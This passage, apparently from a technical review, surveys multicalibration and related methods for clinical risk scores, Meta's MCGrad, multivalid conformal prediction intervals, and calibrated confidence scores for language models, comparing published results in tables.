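The model was useful, but it is a limited test of multicalibration. The correction used only age and sex because the team distrusted the Chinese data on other illnesses. The team also compared the corrected model's calibration only with the uncorrected model's, which predicted a different and rarer outcome. A simpler adjustment might therefore have worked as well.

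Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, applied the method closer to its original purpose. They tested it on two risk scores that doctors already use, the Pooled Cohort Equations for cardiovascular disease (1,021,041 patients) and FRAX for fractures (1,116,324 patients). They formed groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. Both scores were well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in many groups. The study measured calibration-in-the-large, which compares average predicted risk with the actual event rate. After correction, its variance across groups fell by 98.8% for the cardiovascular score and 94.3% for the fracture score.

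These results come from patients whose data was not used to train the algorithm. The team kept 30% of the data for testing and required at least 5,000 people per group, but did not test the method at another institution, according to a review by Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*. Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this limitation in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, which Reingold co-wrote. They applied corrected models to populations that differed from the original in place and time, or through migration. The correction still reduced average group error by 71.8%.

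The COVID-19 study cites the 2017 version of the multicalibration paper as the source of its algorithm, and the 2021 study describes its method as an adaptation of that algorithm. But the COVID-19 procedure only matches group averages, so it achieves multiaccuracy, not full multicalibration. Kapash and colleagues use the term "multiaccuracy" for their own method.

### Is post-processing worth the trouble?

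Each Israeli study covered one health system and one or two models. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as "Black women" in census data or reviews containing the word "book". They tested HKRR and the HJZ family of algorithms, which Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao designed as a game between two learners. For comparison, they left some models uncorrected and recalibrated others with standard methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression, which fits an increasing curve from scores to outcomes.

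Their main measure was the calibration error in the worst-off group. On MEPS, a dataset of about 11,000 people from a US survey of medical care, the best settings of each method gave these errors:

| Model | Uncorrected | HKRR | HJZ | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
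| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neural networks and logistic regression were about as good without correction as with it. This fits theoretical work suggesting that minimizing an ordinary loss can make a model multicalibrated as a side effect. Naive Bayes, the support vector machine and the decision tree had large errors, and multicalibration helped. Isotonic regression gave naive Bayes most of the same benefit, but it slightly increased the error for the worst group in the other two models, so it can't always replace multicalibration.

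HKRR has the same error and the same 83.5% accuracy for every model, presumably because the winning setting gave all the training data to HKRR and none to the model itself. That would also explain why the neural network lost almost three percentage points of accuracy.

Dividing the data between training and correction is a general difficulty. A neural network often fits its training data so closely that no group violations remain to correct, so the algorithms need data that the model has not seen. On a mortgage dataset, the worst group's error was lowest when the researchers reserved 40% of the data for correction, but accuracy was highest when they reserved 10%. Reusing the training data for correction sometimes worked, but on a credit card dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models.

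The algorithms also overfitted easily, and researchers working with language models had the same problem. The best HJZ setting varied from case to case, with at least 15 different settings performing best across 30 tabular experiments, and many settings gave no improvement over the uncorrected model. Calibrated models had only about 0.02 to 0.03 of error to remove.

Multicalibration did better in several experiments. On the mortgage data, it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 even for neural networks and logistic regression. On images and text, HKRR improved on ordinary training in five of six experiments. The largest gain was for an image model that detects cancer in lymph node tissue, where the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and on a dataset of online comments it had a lower error than HKRR (0.032 against 0.043).

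Hansen and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with the idea of multicalibration and the HKRR algorithm, but they object to its routine use. They recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking whether the worst group's error is acceptable. They reached largely the same conclusions with a second set of groups on the tabular data.

### Meta's reply

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, viewed multicalibration more favorably after building a system for it at Meta, where hundreds of models now use it. MCGrad uses gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard technique that adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Its main idea is to give the trees the original model's prediction as an extra input.

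A tree can then split on both the features and the current prediction. One branch might contain people under 30 in a certain country whose current prediction is between 0.2 and 0.3. HKRR examines the same kind of set, a group restricted to a band of predictions, but here users only name the features that matter and don't have to list the groups.

Correcting the predictions moves people into different bands, where new errors may appear. MCGrad therefore runs another round with the new predictions as input, and continues until the loss on held-out data stops falling. If even the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged. On 6 of 11 public datasets, the multicalibration error was more than twice as high when MCGrad stopped after one round.

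On those datasets, Tax and colleagues corrected a logistic regression model and measured the average reduction in multicalibration error over two sets of groups. "All groups" is a very large set generated by combining features, and "named groups" is a list of fewer than 15 groups per dataset. The table includes a rival method from 2025, DFMC, which also uses boosted trees but needs a list of groups.

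| Method | All groups | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| DFMC | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| HKRR | 1.4% | 36% |

HKRR can only correct groups on its list, which helps explain the large gap between 56.1% and 1.4%. On the named groups, which were on its list, HKRR cut the error by 36%, and DFMC nearly matched MCGrad. MCGrad's clearest advantages are that it doesn't need the list and stays fast. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, while HKRR took about 5,000.

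In live tests on 27 models, Meta also compared MCGrad with Platt scaling, which fits a simple S-shaped curve to a model's scores. MCGrad did significantly better on 24, and Meta switched those to the MCGrad version. On a second platform, MCGrad improved log loss, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities, for 88.7% of 120 models. The median improvement was only 1.39%.

Expected calibration error rose by at least 7.6% for the worst-affected tenth of models, and by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth in a later sample of 65. Tax and colleagues inspected some of these cases and mostly blamed engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. That is plausible, but such mistakes are common, and a check on held-out data can't protect against them.

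Tax and colleagues argue that their results contradict Hansen and colleagues' findings that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can reduce accuracy. Differences in dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. Both teams used several of the same datasets, and on the two smallest of these, MEPS and the credit card data, MCGrad reduced the error over all groups by only 2.8% and 4%. Its largest reduction, 93%, was on a census dataset with 3.2 million records, 16 times as many as the largest tabular dataset in Hansen and colleagues' study.

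The live tests are also weaker evidence for multicalibration than they look. Platt scaling only rescales a model's scores and cannot change their order. MCGrad trains additional trees on the features, so it can learn patterns the original model missed. In one live test it raised a measure of ranking quality from 0.53 to 0.66, which no rescaling of the scores could have done. We should expect this if multicalibration is a form of boosting, but the tests don't show how much of the gain further ordinary boosting would have achieved.

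Meta tested its own system, and the production results cover predictive performance and overall calibration, but not errors by group or effects on disadvantaged people. The company's engineers wanted better predictions and would not accept losses in accuracy, so MCGrad is good evidence that the 2018 idea has commercial value but very little evidence about fairness. Tax and colleagues credit the 2018 paper with introducing multicalibration, but their algorithm draws at least as much on gradient boosting.

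### Who chooses the groups?

In practice, someone has to choose the groups, however large the collection may be in theory. Hansen and colleagues point out that any imperfect predictor fails on some group, such as the set of people it gets wrong. They therefore used only groups based on sensitive features, each with at least 0.5% of the data. The 2021 Israeli study similarly set a minimum of 5,000 people per group. Both limits exclude the smallest minorities, for whom a model is likely to have the least data.

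Tax and colleagues report that many engineers at Meta struggled to define relevant groups, and that the right groups may change with laws or company policy. Choosing features is easier, but MCGrad still can't find a group that differs only in something the company doesn't record, such as ethnicity. Its stopping rule also uses the average loss over everyone, so it can accept a round that improves predictions for most people but worsens them for a small group.

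### Rare outcomes

The 2018 definition allows the same absolute error α everywhere, which is a loose standard where the event is rare. In the Israeli COVID-19 data, 1 of 942 patients in their twenties died, and 50 of 186 in their eighties. With a tolerance of one percentage point, a model could give the younger group an average risk of 1.1%, about ten times too high, and still pass. The same tolerance is small relative to the older group's 27% death rate. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* used this tolerance (α = 0.01) in its main results.

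*Proportional Multicalibration* (La Cava, Lett and Wan, 2022) modifies the definition to limit the error in each group and band as a percentage of the event rate there. A group with a low event rate then can't have a much larger relative error than a group with a high one.

The error measure in *MCGRAD* is meant to separate real miscalibration from chance, but it also partly adjusts for how rare an event is. For a group of a given size, it scales the permitted error with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. If the risk falls from 50% to 0.5%, the permitted error shrinks about sevenfold, but as a fraction of the risk it becomes about 14 times larger.

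A proportional standard requires far more data. Estimating an event rate of 50% with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 cases, while a rate of 0.1% takes about 100,000. Few minority groups in a typical dataset are that large, and each band of predictions needs enough cases of its own.

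## Prediction intervals and confidence scores for language models

Multicalibration was first defined for predictions of an event's probability. Many predictions concern numbers instead, such as a person's income or blood pressure, and users often want an interval that contains the true value with a chosen probability, say 90%.

### Conformal prediction and its gap

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into such intervals. Its most common form, split conformal prediction, has three steps.

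1. Train a model on part of the data and keep the other n cases as a calibration set.
2. Give each calibration case a score for how far off the model was, such as the absolute difference between prediction and outcome.
3. Rank the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus this threshold.

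With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If a new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the interval contains the true value at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad model, although its intervals will be wide.

The coverage of a 90% prediction interval is an average over everyone, so it could be 95% for four fifths of people and 70% for the rest. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation*, give the example of a patient who is told that a drug will bring her diastolic blood pressure to between 70 and 80, with 95% coverage. The interval may be correct for 95% of all patients even if the drug tends to raise blood pressure in patients like her.

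Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every combination of features. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) explain in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* that no method can guarantee this from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. The same obstacle arose for individual probabilities in the 2018 paper, and researchers working on intervals adopted the same compromise, a guarantee for each of many overlapping groups.

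### A first attempt with variances

Jung and colleagues extended multicalibration from averages to variances and higher moments, which describe how widely outcomes spread. A predicted mean μ and variance σ² give an interval through Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The range

μ ± σ/√δ

contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − δ.

Unlike its mean, a group's variance is not generally the average of its subgroups' variances. Suppose half of a population always has outcome 0 and the other half always has outcome 1. The correct variance for each half is 0, but the variance across everyone is 1/4. Even perfect predictions would therefore fail a test that compares a predicted variance with the variance of outcomes among everyone who received that prediction. Jung and colleagues instead check variances only among people who share both a predicted mean and a predicted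 variance. Correcting either prediction changes the groups on which the other should be checked, so their algorithm alternates between the two. They prove that it stops after a small number of rounds.

The resulting intervals are valid within every sufficiently large group, but they are usually wider than necessary. For 90% coverage, Chebyshev's inequality requires 3.2 standard deviations on each side. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, 1.64 is enough, and the wider interval contains 99.8% of them.

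### From means to quantiles

A more direct approach is to calibrate the threshold itself. Let s(x, y) be the score of outcome y for a person with features x, and let f(x) be that person's threshold, which may now differ between people. The intervals have multivalid coverage at rate q if, for every group G and every threshold value τ,

Pr[s(x, y) ≤ f(x) | x in G, f(x) = τ] = q.

Multicalibration requires the average outcome to equal the prediction in each group and level set. Here, the share of scores within the threshold τ must equal q. If this didn't have to hold for each value of τ, a method could reach 90% coverage by giving nine people in ten an interval that covers everything and the tenth an empty one.

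Gupta and co-authors proved in 2022 that a forecaster can achieve this online, even if an adversary chooses the cases. Their algorithm was impractical because it had to solve an exponentially large optimization problem in every round. *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) made the task practical by having the forecaster choose a single threshold instead of both endpoints of an interval. For each band of thresholds, its algorithm, MVP, adds up the past coverage errors of the groups that the new person belongs to, giving large errors more weight. It then looks for two neighboring bands, one where the sum shows too little coverage and one where it shows too much, and chooses at random between two almost identical thresholds on either side of their border. It sets the probabilities so that the expected effects on the two sums nearly cancel.

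The error bound also improved. If a group and band have occurred together n times in T rounds, the earlier bound on their coverage error was about √T/n, and the new one is about 1/√n. Ignoring constants, for T = 10,000 and n = 100, the earlier bound is 1, which is uninformative because coverage error can't exceed 1, while the new bound is 0.1. The constant in the new bound grows with the number of groups and bands, though.

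One test shows why the condition on thresholds matters. Bastani and colleagues fed MVP 5,283 scores that rose steadily from 0 to 0.5, so each was higher than all the previous ones. Split conformal prediction would never have covered the next score. Adaptive Conformal Inference, an online method that guarantees only average coverage, mostly used the largest possible threshold and occasionally a lower one that failed to cover the score. Its intervals averaged 1.839 in width, compared with 0.526 for MVP.

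MVP has to learn the true outcome after each prediction, which is often impossible once a model is in use. Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, gave an algorithm, BatchMVP, that needs only a fixed calibration set:

1. Start with any thresholds, rounded to a grid.
2. For each group and threshold value, find the people who match both. Multiply their share of the population by the square of their coverage error.
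3. Take the combination with the largest result and shift the threshold of everyone in it to the grid point that brings coverage closest to q.
4. Repeat until the remaining error in every group is within the tolerance.

Suppose a model predicts incomes, the target coverage is 90%, and the listed groups are the whole population and a minority that makes up a fifth of it. A threshold of $10,000 covers 70% of the minority and 95% of everyone else.

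| | Threshold, minority | Threshold, others | Coverage, minority | Coverage, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10,000 | $10,000 | 70% | 95% |
| After first correction | $16,000 | $10,000 | 90% | 95% |
| After second correction | $16,000 | $8,000 | 90% | 90% |

The whole population passes at first because its coverage is exactly 90%. Correcting one group then exposes the opposite error among everyone else, as in the HKRR lending example.

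The proof that the HKRR loop ends relies on squared error, which the mean minimizes, while BatchMVP uses the pinball loss, which a quantile minimizes. For a threshold τ and score s, the loss is q(s − τ) if the score exceeds the threshold and (1 − q)(τ − s) otherwise. With q = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 if the threshold is too low by 1 and 0.1 if it is too high by 1. Raising the threshold therefore lowers the average loss as long as more than 10% of scores lie above it. Every correction lowers this loss, and the bound on the number of corrections doesn't depend on the number of groups. The proof assumes that scores don't concentrate at a single value, which adding a little random noise can ensure.

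The worst-case sample size is enormous, with a leading constant of 92,928, but the algorithm stopped after about 11 corrections on California census data.

### Coverage by race and sex

That census test compared four ways to build 90% intervals for people's incomes in the ten largest US states. Jung and colleagues defined seven overlapping groups, five by race and two by sex, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. Split conformal prediction, which uses one threshold for everyone, covered some groups too rarely and others too often. An older method, which computes a threshold for each group and gives each person the largest threshold among their groups, covered some groups far too often and generally produced much wider intervals. BatchMVP came very close to 90% coverage in every group.

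A simpler algorithm from the same paper, BatchGCP, did the same. It adds one number to a person's threshold for each group they belong to, and chooses all the numbers at once to minimize the pinball loss. It guarantees coverage within groups but not at each threshold, so it corresponds to multiaccuracy. BatchGCP had slightly better group coverage, while BatchMVP was better calibrated at each threshold. In a synthetic test with 20 groups, BatchMVP missed the target by up to one percentage point in some groups.

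The results are encouraging for groups with plenty of data. But the researchers left out four of the nine race categories in the census data because those categories had the fewest people, so the test doesn't cover the smallest minorities.

### Exact coverage for listed groups

BatchGCP is less reliable when the calibration set is small relative to the number of groups, because it fits its thresholds to the calibration cases and they suit those cases slightly better than new ones. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, its coverage fell noticeably below 90% when there were only 10 or 20 calibration cases per fitted parameter.

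Gibbs and colleagues solve this by including the new person in the fit. The person's outcome is unknown, so the method adds each possible value in turn to the calibration data, as if it were the true outcome, and refits the thresholds. The value stays in the prediction set if its score is within the fitted threshold. A shortcut avoids trying every value. Because the fit treats the new person exactly like the others, coverage should no longer be worse on new cases.

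With k groups and n calibration cases, coverage in a group that makes up a fraction p of the population is at least 90% and, if the scores vary continuously, at most

90% + k/((n + 1)p).

With 20 groups, 9,999 cases and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, coverage for that group is between 90% and 92%. A randomized version achieves exactly 90%. For a group that makes up 0.2% of the population, the upper limit is too loose to be useful, so its members may get needlessly wide intervals. The guarantee also extends to new populations in which the listed groups are more common than in the calibration data.

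The new method's guarantee is weaker than BatchGCP's in one respect. It averages over all the calibration sets that might have been drawn, while BatchGCP's holds for most individual calibration sets, which matters to a hospital that calibrates only once. In the simulations, however, the new method's coverage stayed close to 90% from one calibration set to the next. Like BatchGCP, the new method doesn't control coverage at each threshold.

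Later work draws on the 2018 paper to varying degrees. *Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* extends the 2018 definition and uses the 2018 algorithm, but also notes that Ehud Lehrer in 2001 and Alvaro Sandroni and co-authors in 2003 had proved results on online forecasting general enough to include multicalibration, though without efficient algorithms. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* presents BatchMVP as an extension of the 2018 algorithm. Bastani and colleagues call their condition closely related to multicalibration, but their algorithm builds on an online algorithm by Gupta and co-authors. Gibbs and colleagues trace their relaxed form of coverage to econometrics and cite the 2018 paper as a source for its other name, "multi-accuracy". Rothblum co-wrote none of these papers, while Aaron Roth, who had worked on the rival subgroup fairness conditions of 2018, co-wrote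 the first three.

### Confidence scores for language models

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently, so users would benefit from an estimate of the probability that a given answer is correct. A score that is calibrated overall can still be badly calibrated on particular subjects. For example, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* that it could be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals.

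Prompts don't come with recorded attributes such as age or sex that could define groups, so "Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs" uses two methods to construct them. One converts prompts into numerical vectors that reflect their meaning, then clusters the vectors. The other asks a language model yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it concerns mathematics or requires high-school knowledge. The initial confidence score is the probability a model assigns to "True", relative to "False", when asked whether the answer is true or false.

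They then corrected the scores with several algorithms. The table shows Brier scores (mean squared differences between probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better) on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each Brier score is an average over four models from 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than current ones.

| Correction | Uses groups? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.3045 |
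| Multicalibration, close to the 2018 algorithm | Yes | 0.2517 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.2300 |
| Simple scaling | No | 0.2281 |
| Multicalibration, improved | Yes | 0.2254 |
| Correct averages in each group only | Yes | 0.2239 |

Giving every answer a probability of 50% would score 0.25. The raw scores were worse than this baseline, and the near-original algorithm, which overfitted, was slightly worse than it. The improved version reduces overfitting in three ways. It corrects larger sets, such as all answers in a group with a confidence of at most 0.3, instead of narrow bands. It fits a curve to each set rather than shifting all its scores equally. It also stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls or the next set would be too small.

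Most of the improvement came from simple scaling, a close relative of Platt scaling. Across six benchmarks, the improved multicalibration algorithm never beat it by more than 0.0043. On MMLU, the best method was multiaccuracy, which only corrects group averages. Hansen and colleagues found that simple recalibration captures much of the benefit, and this seems to be true here too.

The results within subjects favor multicalibration a little more. Detommaso and colleagues formed groups from the yes-or-no questions and measured calibration on MMLU's 16 topics, which the algorithm had not used. The improved algorithm had a lower error than simple scaling on all 16, though mostly by small margins. In law, the improved algorithm reduced the squared calibration error from 0.1263 to 0.0085, while scaling alone reduced it to 0.0096. These errors correspond to typical gaps between confidence and accuracy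 of about 36, 9 and 10 percentage points.

Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, used multicalibration as one step in a detection system meant for production. They computed several confidence scores, calibrated each, combined them with logistic regression and flagged answers whose combined score crossed a threshold. No single score was best on every dataset, and a well-chosen combination of scores that take little compute could match or beat methods that take more.

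### Groups based on reasoning

Topics may be the wrong groups if a model's errors depend more on how it reached an answer than on the subject. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses this text to form additional groups. A second language model answers questions about the reasoning, such as whether it expresses uncertainty, revises an earlier claim or checks a step independently.

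Grouping answers by features of the reasoning revealed errors that topic groups had missed. After multicalibration by topic, computer-security answers with a confidence between 70% and 80% looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and 74.7% of them correct. But when the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The samples are small, with about 34 answers in the first group (inferred from the percentages) and 53 in the second, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

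In October 2026, Fedorova and colleagues reported these Brier scores for Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights:

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| One group of all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
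| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding reasoning groups to topics reduced the error by 4.5% to 15.0%, though plain recalibration still accounts for most of the total improvement. Reasoning groups alone did better than topics alone on three of the four benchmarks. They also improved calibration within topics compared with plain recalibration, although the algorithm never saw the topics. One reason is that, in many subjects, plain recalibration left scores too high for answers with hesitant reasoning and too low for the others.

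Calibration by topic was about the same with and without the reasoning groups, so the lower Brier scores come mainly from telling good and bad answers apart within a topic. As with MCGrad, this makes it hard to separate the value of multicalibration from that of extra information. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary model trained on the same yes-or-no answers, which might have done as well. Fedorova and colleagues argue for using the answers as groups because this preserves calibration by topic and works with any initial score.

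The method needs only some statistical relationship between the written reasoning and the model's errors, so the reasoning doesn't have to faithfully reflect how the model computed its answer. The scores aren't used in training, so they don't train the model to disguise its reasoning.

### Longer answers

A single confidence score for a whole response is of limited use when three of its four claims are right. In *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) split responses into claims of at most 15 words and calibrate a confidence score for each. They use ordinary calibration, without guarantees for groups.

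The results were mixed. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the method's expected calibration error was 0.006, compared with 0.096 for ordinary rescaling of whole responses. For Llama 3.1 it was 0.200, much worse than the 0.046 of the uncorrected scores. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, the method's claim-level error for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for ordinary rescaling. GPT-4o produced confident claims based on false premises, and the method reproduced that confidence. Multicalibration could in principle correct such errors if false-premise questions formed a group, but the system would first have to identify those questions.

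### What the guarantee requires

All group-based methods for language models have to determine which groups a prompt belongs to before they can adjust the score. Clustering takes little computation, but asking a model yes-or-no questions adds computation and delay to every answer, and its replies may be wrong. Groups based on reasoning also require access to the reasoning text.

The guarantee also holds only for prompts that resemble the calibration data. Detommaso and colleagues warn that it doesn't hold for adversarial prompts, and Fedorova and colleagues note that a predictor calibrated on trivia may do badly on politics. In their tests, each predictor did best on its own benchmark, although those that used reasoning groups transferred well to others. Online methods such as MVP can adapt to changing prompts, but only if someone keeps checking which answers were correct.
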